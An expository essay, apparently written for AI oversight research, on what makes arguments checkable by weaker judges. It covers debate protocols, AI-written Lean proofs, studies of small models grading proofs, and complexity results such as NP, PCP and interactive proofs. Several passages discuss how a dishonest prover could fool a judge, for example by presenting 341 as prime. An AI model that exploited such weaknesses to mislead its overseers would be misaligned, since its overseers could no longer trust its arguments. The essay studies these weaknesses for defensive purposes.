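The first remainder is −1, and squaring it gives 1, so 2^8052 leaves a remainder of 1. Let k be the smallest positive exponent for which 2^k leaves 1. Then k divides 8052. If k were less than 8052, it would also divide one of the four exponents in the table, and that power would leave 1 too. None of the four powers does, so k is 8052. The powers of 2 therefore run through 8052 different remainders before they repeat, and these must be all the whole numbers from 1 to 8052. Since 8053 is odd, it shares no factor greater than 1 with any power of 2, or with the remainder that power leaves. So no number from 2 to 8052 divides 8053, which means it is prime.

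The certificate consists of only the factorisation and the four remainders, and no composite number has a valid one. For a number this small, the 24 trial divisions are much easier by hand than checking the certificate. The four powers take about twenty multiplications, each followed by a division by 8053, and the judge must also confirm that 2, 3, 11 and 61 are prime. The certificate saves work when the number is larger.

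A judge who can do the arithmetic but doesn't know the theorem learns only that some calculations are correct, and can't tell the real theorem from a false one. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that 341 is prime because 2^340 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 341. The calculation is right, since 2^10 = 1024 = 3 × 341 + 1, and 2^340 is the 34th power of 2^10. Every odd prime passes this test, by Fermat's little theorem, but so do some composite numbers, including 341, which is 11 × 31.

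Someone who holds the first position can answer that the certificate alone was incomplete and that the explanation below the table is part of the argument. With the explanation included, the reader no longer needs to know the theorem. But the explanation relies on k dividing 8052 without showing why, so a reader who can't see the reason needs another paragraph. Adding every missing paragraph eventually produces a formal proof in Hilbert's sense, which almost nobody would want to read.

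The false test also shows why the class of provers matters. Only three of the 831 composite numbers up to 1,000 pass it: 341, 561 and 645. A judge who accepts every number that passes will wrongly accept about 0.4% of composites picked at random, but every composite offered by a prover who picks from those three, even though the judge and the form of argument are the same in both cases. The judge's budget can matter just as much, since a judge who knows the theorem but has 45 seconds and no calculator can't finish the multiplications.

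### Arguments in a form that people can judge

In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving distinguish steps that a person can judge from steps that only an AI system can judge. They use the *extended Church–Turing thesis* to defend debate against the objection that some AI computations can't be broken into steps that a person can judge. The thesis holds that a simple standard computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the original time. If human judgement and the AI system's work are both computations, a human-judgeable version of the work must exist, and it can't be exponentially longer than the AI-judgeable one.

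The human-judgeable form of an argument can still be far too long. If it has the square of the number of steps in the AI-judgeable form, a million steps become a trillion. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe a language model that has learned efficient shortcuts from its training data. A version of its argument that people can judge might be about as long as the whole data set, so the model could not write it out.

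A simulation may also fail to show that an answer is true. A person could check any single multiplication in a full record of a neural network's calculations, but the record would prove only that the network gives that answer. To show that it is also true, the prover needs an argument that the network's shortcuts are reliable, and the thesis doesn't guarantee that one exists.

Researchers also disagree about whether a judge can follow an argument that relies on concepts the judge doesn't have. Suppose an inventor tells a company director that a box can produce electricity forever, and uses it to light a lamp. An engineer objects that energy is conserved, that electricity is a form of energy and that the box contains no endless supply, so the box must eventually stop. In a debate, the inventor has to dispute one of these premises. The two then divide that premise into smaller claims until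 they reach one the director can test, such as the result of an experiment. Supporters of debate say the director can pick the right winner without understanding why energy is conserved.

Critics reply that someone who lacks the concepts that connect the experiments can't justify a general law from any practical number of them. Without the concept of energy, the director would have to consider each type of machine separately, and the inventor could point to the sun as something that never seems to run down.

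This disagreement is partly about how large a gap to expect between the judge and the debaters. If the judge is only slightly weaker and has plenty of time, the debaters may be able to teach the missing concepts, as the explanation of the certificate is meant to do for a judge who knows only arithmetic. Supporters hope to keep the gap small by using each trusted system to help oversee the next. Critics think differences between people are already large enough to make some explanations fail. The example of the box can't settle this, because nobody has measured how often such explanations succeed.

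### What philosophers ask of a proof

Philosophers of mathematics faced a similar question after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. The computer worked through more cases than a person could check by hand. In a 1979 article, Thomas Tymoczko argued that proofs had traditionally been *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician could look over the whole proof and verify it. He concluded that anyone who accepts the four-colour theorem relies partly on a kind of experiment, which is running the computer. Whether a proof is surveyable depends on how much a human reader can get through, even though the term may seem to describe only the text.

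In 2009, Kenny Easwaran proposed the condition that a proof be *transferable*, meaning that experts can become convinced of its conclusion by considering the steps alone, without relying on the author's word. He used this condition to explain why mathematicians don't accept probabilistic tests as proofs. If an author reports that a number passed a test with many randomly chosen values, readers can repeat the calculations, but they can't tell whether the author really chose the values at random.

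Freivalds' test of a matrix product has the same weakness if the prover runs it. A dishonest prover could report a column that misses the error, such as (1, 0) in the earlier example, and every calculation in the report would be correct. The test protects reviewers only if they pick the column themselves. Transferability is therefore partly a condition on provers, since a transferable proof must convince readers who assume nothing about the author's honesty.

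Silvia De Toffoli has proposed *shareability*, the requirement that people with the relevant training be able to grasp an argument's content and its supposed correctness. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede apply this idea to recent AI proofs and argue that a proof should also give people insight. They acknowledge that mathematicians' proofs often contain gaps, small mistakes and tacit assumptions, and rely on what the community already knows. Few such proofs, as written, meet Hilbert's definition of a proof, but trained readers can follow them.

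An overseer may not also need an argument to give insight into why its conclusion is true. Dividing 8053 by each of the 24 primes below its square root explains very little about why it is prime, but anyone who checks the divisions and knows that a composite number must have a prime factor no larger than its square root can be sure that it is.

### Proofs that only a machine has checked

Recent mathematics includes extreme cases of arguments that a program can check but people cannot. A small program called the *kernel* checks each step of a proof written in Lean, the language behind Kambhamettu and colleagues' explorable proofs. OpenAI published results from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (6 October 2026), many of them with Lean versions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems, 42% of them with a complete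 Lean certificate. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third.

One of the papers claims to prove that the Riemann zeta function, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had been unable to exclude them. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper is 199 pages long and the formal statement of the theorem is nine lines. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that people had already edited the text for readability. Mathematicians have to read the paper unless they trust the kernel, in which case they can read just the nine lines and the definitions they use.

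A few weeks later, the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł said he had condensed the argument to half a page, as Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports. That version could be the most legible one for a specialist who can supply the missing steps, but the kernel could not check it, because the kernel accepts only complete proofs in its own language.

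The kernel also can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Four days after the release, when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A different kind of mismatch had already appeared in OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen compared the paper with its Lean code and found that they did not correspond. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, but by a different proof. If so, the kernel's approval doesn't show that the argument in the paper is correct.

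The two kinds of judge differed most in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. It was 17.4 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no paper to explain it. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof. Superinteressante reports that they first checked that Alpöge had proved the right statement, for which Mathlib already had an expert-reviewed definition. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that programmers have written the kernel in several languages, so that one version can expose a bug in another.

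*Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version of the proof would fill 60,000 pages. At five minutes a page, one person would need about two and a half years of full-time work to read it. Alpöge had first claimed that it would fill more than 250,000 pages, then said that this was a joke.

This proof is as good as a ten-line proof by Hilbert's definition, but it is not surveyable in Tymoczko's sense. Still, nobody has to trust Alpöge, because anyone with enough computing power can rerun the kernel. In that respect the proof is better than an author's report of random tests. The simplest description is that there are two judges, a mathematician working alone, who can't check the proof, and a mathematician with the kernel, who only has to check the statement and have grounds for trusting the software.

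Proofs written for people also have hidden errors. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, takes up tens of thousands of pages that no one person had fully understood. The start-up Axiom Math translated it into Lean and, according to Quanta Magazine, reported 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers.

### Whether judges agree on which reasoning is legible

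If legibility belonged to the argument, different judges would find the same arguments easy to use. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito tested something close to this in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026). They collected 84,396 pieces of written reasoning by 12 models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic questions from law-school admission tests. They took the reasoning that led to correct answers, cut it off at every third sentence, and asked a weaker model to continue from each point. *Transfer utility* is the weaker model's average accuracy across these points. Reasoning that skips essential steps should score badly, because the weaker model can't fill them in.

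Two weak models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, ranked the 12 models in much the same order. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Rankings from stronger models, including one with 70 billion parameters, correlated with Phi's at 0.74 to 0.93. This is good evidence that some texts are more useful than others to a wide range of readers, as the first position predicts.

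Models that solved more problems tended to write less useful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but ranked 11th for transfer utility, while OpenReasoning-32B ranked second with 58% accuracy. The tendency is loose, though, since Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the most accurate models and ranked first for transfer utility. Longer reasoning also scored higher on transfer utility, but the correlation with accuracy barely changed when the researchers controlled for length.

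Continuing an argument is a different task from checking it. To test checking, Roytburg and colleagues had another model insert an error into correct mathematical reasoning and carry it through to a wrong answer. They then asked the small models whether the reasoning was correct. Phi found more of the errors in reasoning by models with high transfer utility (a correlation of +0.62), while Llama found fewer (−0.75). The models at the two ends of the scale show the contrast:

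| Author of the original reasoning | Transfer utility on mathematics | Errors found by Phi | Errors found by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.60 | 87.7% | 25.9% |
| Magistral-Small | 0.34 | 70.4% | 52.8% |

Llama was a very poor judge, so this isn't evidence that it checks better when the reasoning is terse. The average of its success rates on correct and incorrect reasoning was 40%, when guessing would give 50%. A more likely explanation is that a judge needs some minimum skill before a clearer argument helps. The results on science questions fit this explanation, since all the judges were close to chance and transfer utility did not predict their performance once the researchers allowed for length. The study included no human judges and no prover trying to deceive, so the stable rankings show broad agreement on what helps a reader continue, but they provide much less evidence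 about what exposes a lie.

### Smaller models as judges of proofs

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) kept the arguments the same and varied the judge. Two leading models and four smaller ones judged AI-written proofs for olympiad-level problems. Human experts had already graded the proofs. Each model's score, the average of the share of correct proofs it accepted and the share of flawed proofs it rejected, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were also less consistent. The share of proofs that received the same verdict in all three runs was up to about 25 percentage points lower for them than for the leading models.

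Most of the gap in accuracy came from the smaller models accepting flawed proofs, which they did 13.3 points more often on average. They rejected correct proofs only about a point more often. Sometimes a judge repeated a flawed step and approved it. Other times it supplied a missing justification itself, then passed the proof as if the author had written that justification.

The results depended on the prompt as well as the model. Prompting GPT-5.2 to grade strictly, step by step, lowered its score by 27.3%, because the model rejected correct proofs. Naik and colleagues then searched for prompts that would help GPT-OSS-120B find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. It found 108 of them with the strictest prompt, and all but three with a set of 12 prompts combined. With one of the 12, the model had to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was more than trivial, which made use of its tendency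 to fill gaps.

Since prompts designed to find errors also produce false alarms, the researchers built a second set of prompts for reaching verdicts. With these, the model gave 12 judgements on each proof, and the proof was accepted if at least eight were favourable. This raised the smaller models' accuracy by up to 9.1 points and brought Qwen3.5-35B roughly level with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judge had better instructions and more computation, while the proofs and the model's weights stayed the same. A claim that a proof is legible to Qwen3.5-35B is therefore incomplete without a description of how the model is used. As in most of these experiments, nobody had written the flawed proofs to fool this judge, so its error rate against a hostile prover may be higher.

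### When a stronger judge does worse

A stronger judge can do at least as well with any argument as a weaker one if it can carry out the weaker judge's method and has at least as much time, because it can copy that method and reach the same verdict. It is guaranteed to do as well only if it is stronger in every respect that matters and actually uses the method.

Two judges often can't be ranked by strength, because some arguments are legible only to the first and others only to the second. The Lean kernel can check 17.4 million lines but cannot use Radziwiłł's half page, while a number theorist may follow the half page but could not read the 17.4 million lines.

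Extra detail can also make an argument worse for an expert. Educational psychologists use the term *expertise reversal effect* for cases where material that helps beginners learn hinders people who already know the subject. In a 1998 study by Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller, new electrical trainees learned better from wiring diagrams with explanations added. Once they had more experience, they did better with the diagrams alone. The usual explanation is that people find it hard to ignore text in front of them, so experts spend effort matching it with what they already know.

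That research measured learning, so it doesn't show that experts miss more errors in a detailed argument. Given enough time, a number theorist can read two pages of explanation about the certificate for 8053 and still reach the right verdict. The effect matters more when time is short, because the expert may use it up on steps that were never in doubt. Lamport's proofs avoid most of this wasted time by letting readers open only the steps they want to examine.

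Knowing more can also let a judge be fooled in new ways. A beginner who accepts a number as prime only after trying every possible prime divisor will reject 341 after finding that 11 divides it. A student who half remembers Fermat's little theorem may accept 341 as prime because 2^340 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 341. The student could do the beginner's divisions and get the right answer, but the shortcut seems to make them unnecessary.

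## Written proofs and spot checks in complexity theory

Complexity theory studies how much time and other resources a computation needs. It avoids the dispute over which judge an argument must satisfy by choosing in advance a *verifier*, an algorithm that always follows its instructions. The prover writes a complete proof before the verifier starts, and the verifier accepts or rejects it. Mathematicians can then prove facts about every text a dishonest prover might write, including texts nobody has thought of yet.

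### Certificates that the verifier reads in full

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of its input's length. School multiplication is an example. Multiplying two 50-digit numbers takes 2,500 single-digit products, and doubling the number of digits multiplies that work by four. Trial division does not run in polynomial time, because adding two digits to a number gives about ten times as many possible divisors to try.

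The class *NP* contains the types of claim that have short proofs a polynomial-time verifier can check. "Short" means that the length of the proof is also at most a fixed power of the length of the claim. O’Donnell (2005), in *The PCP Theorem and Hardness of Approximation*, defines the class by two conditions:

- *Completeness*: for every true claim, the prover can write a short proof that the verifier accepts.
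- *Soundness*: for every false claim, the verifier rejects whatever short text the prover writes.

Such a proof is called a *certificate*. For example, 83 × 97 is a certificate for the claim that 8051 is composite. The verifier checks that the product is 8051 and that neither factor is 1. If a dishonest prover claims that 8053 is composite, no pair of numbers will pass this test, because 8053 is prime. The verifier never rejects a valid certificate and never accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. Kirchner and colleagues' two conditions have the same form, but they hold only approximately for trained models, and only against one family of provers.

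The definition allows the verifier any polynomial amount of time, which can be far more than a person has. An algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a billion of them for a text of 1,000 symbols, which a computer can do easily but a rater with 45 seconds cannot. People also make mistakes, which the definition doesn't account for.

NP also makes precise the hope that checking is easier than finding. The class *P* contains the types of claim that an algorithm can settle in polynomial time without a prover. In *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, Cook and Reckhow (1979) point out that if P and NP were the same, an algorithm could decide in polynomial time whether any given statement of set theory has a proof of at most n symbols, for any length n. A prover would then be much less useful. Nobody has shown that the two classes differ, so even in this setting it is a conjecture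 that checking is generally easier than finding.

### Proofs that need no steps

Unlike an argument tree, the certificate 83 × 97 has no steps, but it can still be a proof under Cook and Reckhow's definition. Let L be a set of true claims, such as all true claims of the form "n is composite". A *proof system* for L is a polynomial-time function f that maps every string of symbols to a claim in L. Every claim in L must be the output for at least one string. If f(x) = y, then x is a proof of y.

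For composite numbers, f could turn "83 × 97" into "8051 is composite" and "5 × 7" into "35 is composite". If the input is gibberish, f returns a fixed true claim, such as "4 is composite". The system is sound because f never returns a false claim, and complete because f can return every true one. Krajíček (2019), in *The Cook-Reckhow definition*, equivalently defines a proof system as any relation "y is a proof of x" that an algorithm can test in polynomial time, provided that every true claim has a proof and no false claim does.

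Algebra supplies proofs that look nothing like a chain of inferences. Suppose a prover claims that three statements cannot all be true: Ann or Bob is coming, Ann is not coming, and Bob is not coming. Let p be 1 if Ann is coming and 0 if she is not, and let q do the same for Bob. The statements become the equations (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0, p = 0 and q = 0. The prover's whole proof can be one line:

(1 − p)(1 − q) + p + (1 − p)q = 1

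The verifier multiplies out the left side and finds that it equals 1 for all values of p and q. But if the three equations held, every term on the left would be 0, so they cannot all hold. Krajíček considers it a great advantage that the definition covers calculations like this one as well as ordinary logic.

Krajíček reports that an ordinary step-by-step logic can efficiently reproduce the proofs of any proof system if it has enough extra axioms, so any proof can in principle be broken into steps. There may be infinitely many of these axioms, and they must be true and easy for an algorithm to recognise. But they need not be obvious to a person, so the steps may do little to help someone understand the proof.

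The definition also separates how easy a proof is to check from how long it is. The time limit for f depends on the length of the proof, not the length of the claim. A list of trial divisions therefore counts as a proof that a number is prime, because the verifier's work is proportional to the length of the list. It is not an NP certificate, because the list for a hundred-digit number would be too long to write down.

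Cook and Reckhow wanted to know whether some proof system has short proofs for every *tautology*, a formula that is true whatever truth values its variables have. "No schedule meets all these requirements" amounts to a tautology, because the corresponding formula is true of every possible schedule. A prover can show that a suitable schedule exists by presenting one, but has nothing so simple to show when claiming that none exists. Edmonds's supervisor wanted to verify a claim of this second kind, that no better solution existed.

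According to Krajíček, most researchers think it unlikely that any proof system has short proofs of all tautologies. If they are right, every format for arguments leaves some tautologies without a proof short enough for a fast verifier to read. Training the prover more or improving the layout would not change that.

### Small steps under fixed rules

A *Frege system*, named after the logician Gottlob Frege, comes closest to the idea of bounded steps. It has a finite list of rules, each a fixed pattern. Cook and Reckhow's adaptation of Frege's own logic needs only six axiom patterns plus the rule in Hilbert's definition of a proof, which derives B from A and "A implies B". A verifier checks each line by matching it and its premises against the patterns.

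Counting the uses of a rule is a poor measure of step size if the count depends on which rules are in the list. Cook and Reckhow prove that this dependence is limited for systems with the same logical symbols. Each rule of one system has a fixed derivation in the other, so a translator can replace every use of the rule with a copy of that derivation. If the longest such derivation has five lines, a proof of 1,000 lines becomes one of at most 5,000. This method doesn't work for a rule that evaluates any product, which would cover Frank Cole's multiplication in one step, because the number of smaller steps the rule replaces grows with the number of digits.

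Lines can still become very long. An *extended* Frege system lets the writer shorten them by introducing a new letter as an abbreviation for a formula. Cook and Reckhow show that no line then has to be longer than a constant times the length of the formula being proved, and that this limit increases the number of lines by at most a constant factor. Each check stays small for an algorithm, which can look up an abbreviation easily. But a person who meets the letter q on line 900 may have to go back to line 12 to see what it stands for, much as Fuller and colleagues' students had to search through structured proofs.

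A *proof assistant* is software for writing proofs of this kind. Its logic is richer than a Frege system's because it has to express claims about numbers, functions and sets, but the software still checks every step under fixed rules. In Lean, for example, the kernel does this checking.

As with OpenAI's Lean proofs, someone still has to decide whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim. Suppose a prover offers a formal proof of this statement:

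For all whole numbers a and b below 90, if a × b = 8051, then a = 1 or b = 1.

No two whole numbers below 90 multiply to 8051, because the largest such product, 89 × 89, is only 7921. A hurried reader might take this statement to mean that 8051 is prime, since a composite number this size must have a factor below 90. But the other factor can be larger, so the statement doesn't show that 8051 is prime. A correct kernel will accept a proof of the statement, and smaller steps in the proof would not expose the reader's error, which is in translating the symbols into meaning.

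The same limit applies to formal work on oversight. Brown-Cohen and his colleagues used Lean to formalise one of their main theorems about debate, which gives good reason to believe that the theorem follows from its definitions. But no proof checker can establish whether those definitions describe real people judging real debates.

### Networks in which each node checks its neighbours

Local checkability has a formal counterpart in the theory of computer networks. Göös and Suomela (2011), in *Locally Checkable Proofs*, consider a network of nodes joined by links. The prover gives every node a label, a string of bits. Each node then checks the labels and links within a fixed distance of itself and accepts or rejects. If the claim about the network is true, some set of labels must make every node accept. If it is false, at least one node must reject, whatever labels the prover chooses. The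 size of the proof is the number of bits in the longest label.

Suppose the nodes are radio transmitters, and linked transmitters must use different frequencies. The prover claims that two frequencies are enough, which means the network is *two-colourable*. To prove this, the prover gives each node a one-bit label, 0 or 1, for its frequency. Each node accepts if all its neighbours have the other label. On a ring of six nodes, the labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 pass. On a ring of five, any labelling gives some pair of neighbours the same label, and both reject.

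It takes more to prove that two frequencies are not enough. A network is not two-colourable exactly when it contains a ring with an odd number of nodes, so the prover can point to such a ring. The prover picks one of its nodes as leader and numbers the nodes around the ring, so that the leader can check whether the count is odd. But numbering alone is not sound. On a ring of ten, which is two-colourable, a dishonest prover could pick two leaders and number each half from 1 to 5. Both leaders would see a count of five and accept.

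To prevent this, every label also contains the leader's name and the node's distance from the leader along a tree of links that reaches every node. Neighbours reject if their labels name different leaders. In a connected network, all the nodes must then agree on one leader, and only the node with that name can take the role. The labels are longer because they hold names and distances. Giving a million nodes different names takes about 20 bits each, and label length is generally proportional to log n, where n is the number of nodes.

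Göös and Suomela prove that this growth is unavoidable. If much shorter labels were enough, then for large n there would be too few patterns of labels to tell apart all the odd rings of n nodes with different names. Some of these rings would therefore have identical labels around a particular link. Cutting two such rings at that link and joining the loose ends would make one ring of 2n nodes. If the rings were chosen well, every node in the new ring would have surroundings that also occur in some odd ring, where it would have accepted. So every node would accept the false claim that the new ring has an odd number of nodes.

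For three frequencies the difference is much larger. Labels of constant size are still enough to prove that three frequencies suffice, but proving that they don't takes labels of at least about n²/log n bits. That is nearly as large as in the crudest proof, which gives every node a map of the entire network in about n² bits. Each node compares its map with its neighbours' maps and works out the answer alone.

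Whether small, separate checks can establish a claim therefore depends on the claim, and its negation may be far harder to prove this way. *Introduction to local certification* (2019) treats label size as a rough measure of how local a property is. Requiring every step of an argument to be local can push the global information into each step. The crude proof, in which each node has to read about the whole network, is still local in the formal sense. The definition also sets no limit on how long a node may compute.

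Labels can carry enough redundancy to survive some errors. *Distributed Local Verification using Proofs with(out) Errors* (2026) lets each node use a hypothetical correction that changes at most i of the given labels. Suppose two nodes' corrections both cover a path of more than 2i nodes. Together they change at most 2i labels, so at least one label on the path is unchanged in both. In a two-colouring, the labels along a path must alternate, so one label determines the rest. The two corrected sets of labels therefore agree along the whole path.

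These proofs don't let a judge make fewer checks. If a prover gives alternating labels to a ring of 1,001 nodes, only the two neighboring nodes with the same label will reject. A judge who inspects five nodes at random has about a 1% chance of picking at least one of them.

### Probabilistically checkable proofs

Sudan (2009) explains in *Probabilistically checkable proofs* that random checks can reveal errors in a proof if its writer chooses the format carefully. The *PCP theorem*, named after these proofs, guarantees that a suitable format exists for every type of claim in NP.

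The verifier first reads the claim and makes some calculations. It then uses a small number of random bits, proportional to log n for a claim of length n, to choose a constant number C of positions in the proof. It reads the bits at those positions, applies a test to them, and accepts or rejects. C does not grow with the length of the claim or the proof. The verifier meets two conditions:

- *Completeness*: if the claim is true, there is a proof that the verifier accepts with probability 1.
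- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/2, whatever the prover writes.

In *Computational Complexity*, Arora and Barak (2007) write this as NP = PCP(log n, 1), where the two entries give the growth in random bits used and in proof positions read. After repeating the check ten times with fresh random choices, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/1,024. In a version due to Johan Håstad, the verifier reads only three bits, but it has a small chance of rejecting a correct proof and a chance slightly above 1/2 of accepting a false claim.

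Arora and Barak also apply the theorem to mathematics as a whole. Whether a statement has a formal proof of at most n symbols is an NP question, because the proof itself is the certificate. Anyone with such a proof can therefore rewrite it so that a verifier needs to read only a few of its bits. The rewriting is mechanical and takes polynomial time. Arora and Barak mention a newspaper headline that announced a "new shortcut" for long mathematical proofs.

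### How the encoding spreads an error

An encoding can make a local change visible almost everywhere. Suppose a prover wants to record the numbers 3 and 5, and does so by listing the remainder of 3 + 5t on division by 101 for every t from 0 to 100. To change the 5 to a 6, the prover has to list the remainders of 3 + 6t instead. The two lists agree only at t = 0, so changing one number changes 100 of the 101 entries.

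A dishonest prover might instead write a list that fits no pair of numbers. The verifier can test for this by picking three evenly spaced values of t and checking that their entries are also evenly spaced. A list that is far from every valid one will often fail this test. If the list is close to a valid one, it effectively commits the prover to a single pair of numbers, and the verifier can test whether that pair meets the conditions of the claim. The original proof of the PCP theorem, which O'Donnell says may have run to 100 pages, uses much more elaborate algebraic encodings.

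*The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification* (Dinur, 2005) gives a shorter proof that shows the error spreading round by round. It starts by expressing a claim as n constraints on some variables. If the claim is false, every assignment of values breaks at least one constraint, but possibly only one. The share of broken constraints may therefore be as low as 1/n, the same weakness as in an ordinary proof with a single false line.

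Dinur treats the variables as nodes of a network and each constraint as a link between two of them. In each round, the prover must give every node a value and also an "opinion" of the values at all nodes within a certain distance. New constraints join nodes that are several links apart. A new constraint holds only if the values and opinions at its two ends agree and satisfy the old constraints around them. If an old constraint is violated, the many new constraints whose routes pass near it fail too. The prover could try to hide the violation by giving different nodes conflicting opinions, but then the constraints that compare those nodes fail.

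This works if no part of the network is easy to cut off, so Dinur first adds links to ensure that. A further operation replaces the long lists of opinions with short values so that the next round can begin. Each round at least doubles the smallest possible share of broken constraints, until that share reaches a fixed level.

Suppose a false claim breaks only one of a million constraints. If the share of broken constraints can double fourteen times, it will rise to about 1.6%. About 180 random checks would then find a broken constraint 95% of the time, up from 0.02%. The fixed level that the theorem guarantees may be lower than 1.6%, but it doesn't depend on the number of constraints. Each round also lengthens the proof, because it multiplies the size of the system by a constant. If that constant were ten, fourteen rounds would make the system a hundred trillion times larger. Dinur also obtains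 much shorter proofs, only slightly longer than n, by starting from a construction by Eli Ben-Sasson and Madhu Sudan.

The list of 24 divisions lacks this protection, so five random checks will usually miss a single false line. Every prime has a short certificate like the one for 8053, so claims that a number is prime are in NP and the PCP theorem applies to them. In the new format, a verifier making five independent spot checks would accept the false claim that 8051 is prime at most 1 time in 32. This limit holds for every text, so it also covers a prover who leaves out a division instead of falsifying one.

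The proof must be complete before the verifier chooses where to look. A prover who saw the positions first might invent bits that pass that one test without making them consistent with the rest of the proof.

### Checkable, unreadable and formal

These proofs are among the most checkable texts anyone has devised, as measured by soundness, but they are almost useless to read. In the list example, only the entry for t = 0 gives one of the original numbers by itself. In a full encoding, a single bit may depend on a large part of the original argument, and a reader who finds that three bits pass a test has learned nothing about why the claim is true. A failed test shows that something is wrong but may not identify a mistaken step that a person could discuss with the prover.

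As with the certificate for 8053, the checks convince only a judge who knows the theorem behind them. The format also does not make the judge's total work small. O'Donnell warns against enthusiastic accounts of the theorem because the verifier's preliminary calculations may take longer than checking an ordinary proof. The verifier reads less of the proof, but that may not help a judge whose scarce resource is time.

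The method also needs a formal claim. To build the encoding, the prover and verifier need an exact procedure for checking an ordinary certificate, so that they can turn each of its operations into constraints. They can do this for multiplication, but not for a person's judgement that a quotation supports a claim about a film, because nobody can write out the operations in that judgement. Brown-Cohen and his colleagues give the example of a law or contract, in which a single misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars and only human judgement can determine what a passage means. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) also point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that the classical results assume a computation with a precise mathematical description.

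A prover could take a person's answers as given and encode only the reasoning from them to the conclusion. The spot checks would then support the claim that the conclusion follows from the answers, but not the answers themselves, which are most of what the judge needs to check for a contract.

The table sets the informal conditions for legibility beside their closest counterparts among written proofs:

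| Informal condition | Formal counterpart | What the match leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The judge has low error rates | A complete and sound verifier, as in NP or a Cook–Reckhow proof system | Judges who make mistakes, and true claims that have no short proof |
| The judge can check steps one at a time | A locally checkable proof on a network | The work done at each node, and the need for every node to check |
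| Each step has a bounded size | A derivation under fixed rules, as in a proof assistant | The number of steps, the effort of recalling definitions, and whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim |
| The argument rests on facts the judge can verify | A certificate that the verifier can test by calculation, such as 83 × 97 | Facts about the world, and whether the prover has withheld evidence |
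| Someone can find any flaw | A probabilistically checkable proof | Which step of the original argument is wrong, whether a person can read the proof, and claims that depend on human judgement |

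## Interactive proofs, debate and human judgement as an oracle

In all the formats of the previous section, the prover finishes writing before the verifier begins. A verifier who can ask questions can check more kinds of claim, but only if it chooses some of its questions at random. If the prover could predict them all, it could write them down in advance with its answers, and the verifier would be reading an ordinary certificate again.

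In an *interactive proof*, a verifier questions a prover and then accepts or rejects a claim. In the definition Chen and colleagues use, the verifier runs in polynomial time and can make random choices, while the prover has unlimited computing power. The verifier must always accept a true claim from the honest prover, but soundness allows a small probability of accepting a false one.

### Two networks and a hidden coin

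Two networks are *isomorphic* if renaming the nodes of one turns it into the other. A ring of six nodes and a pair of separate triangles both have six nodes and six links, and every node has two neighbours, but no renaming turns one into the other. A prover who claims that two networks are isomorphic can simply show the renaming. For the opposite claim, nobody has found a short certificate that works for every pair. An interactive proof handles it as follows:

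1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two networks.
2. The verifier renames its nodes at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which network the verifier chose, and the verifier rejects the claim if the answer is wrong.

If the networks differ, a prover with unlimited computing power can compare the renamed copy with both originals and always answer correctly. If they are isomorphic, the copy could equally well have come from either, so the prover can only guess the coin flip and is right half the time, however powerful it is. With a fresh coin flip each round, a false claim that the networks differ passes all ten rounds with probability 1/1,024.

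The verifier knows the correct answer to every question before asking it, so it could have written the whole conversation alone. Cryptographers call a protocol *zero-knowledge* if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. This simple version is zero-knowledge only if the verifier follows the steps. A verifier who broke the rules could send a third network and learn which of the original two it matches.

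A record of the conversation is not transferable in Easwaran's sense, because the two parties could have made it up together. The record also doesn't explain why the networks differ.

### What one prover can establish

*PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes everything in NP, and Irving and colleagues give further examples, such as perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. Adi Shamir proved that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE, a result usually written IP = PSPACE.

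The proof works by turning logic into arithmetic. Let p be 1 if Ann is coming to a party and 0 if she is not, and define q the same way for Bob. The expression p + q − pq is 1 if at least one of them is coming and 0 otherwise. Its values for the four possible guest lists add up to 3. Suppose a dishonest prover claims the total is 4.

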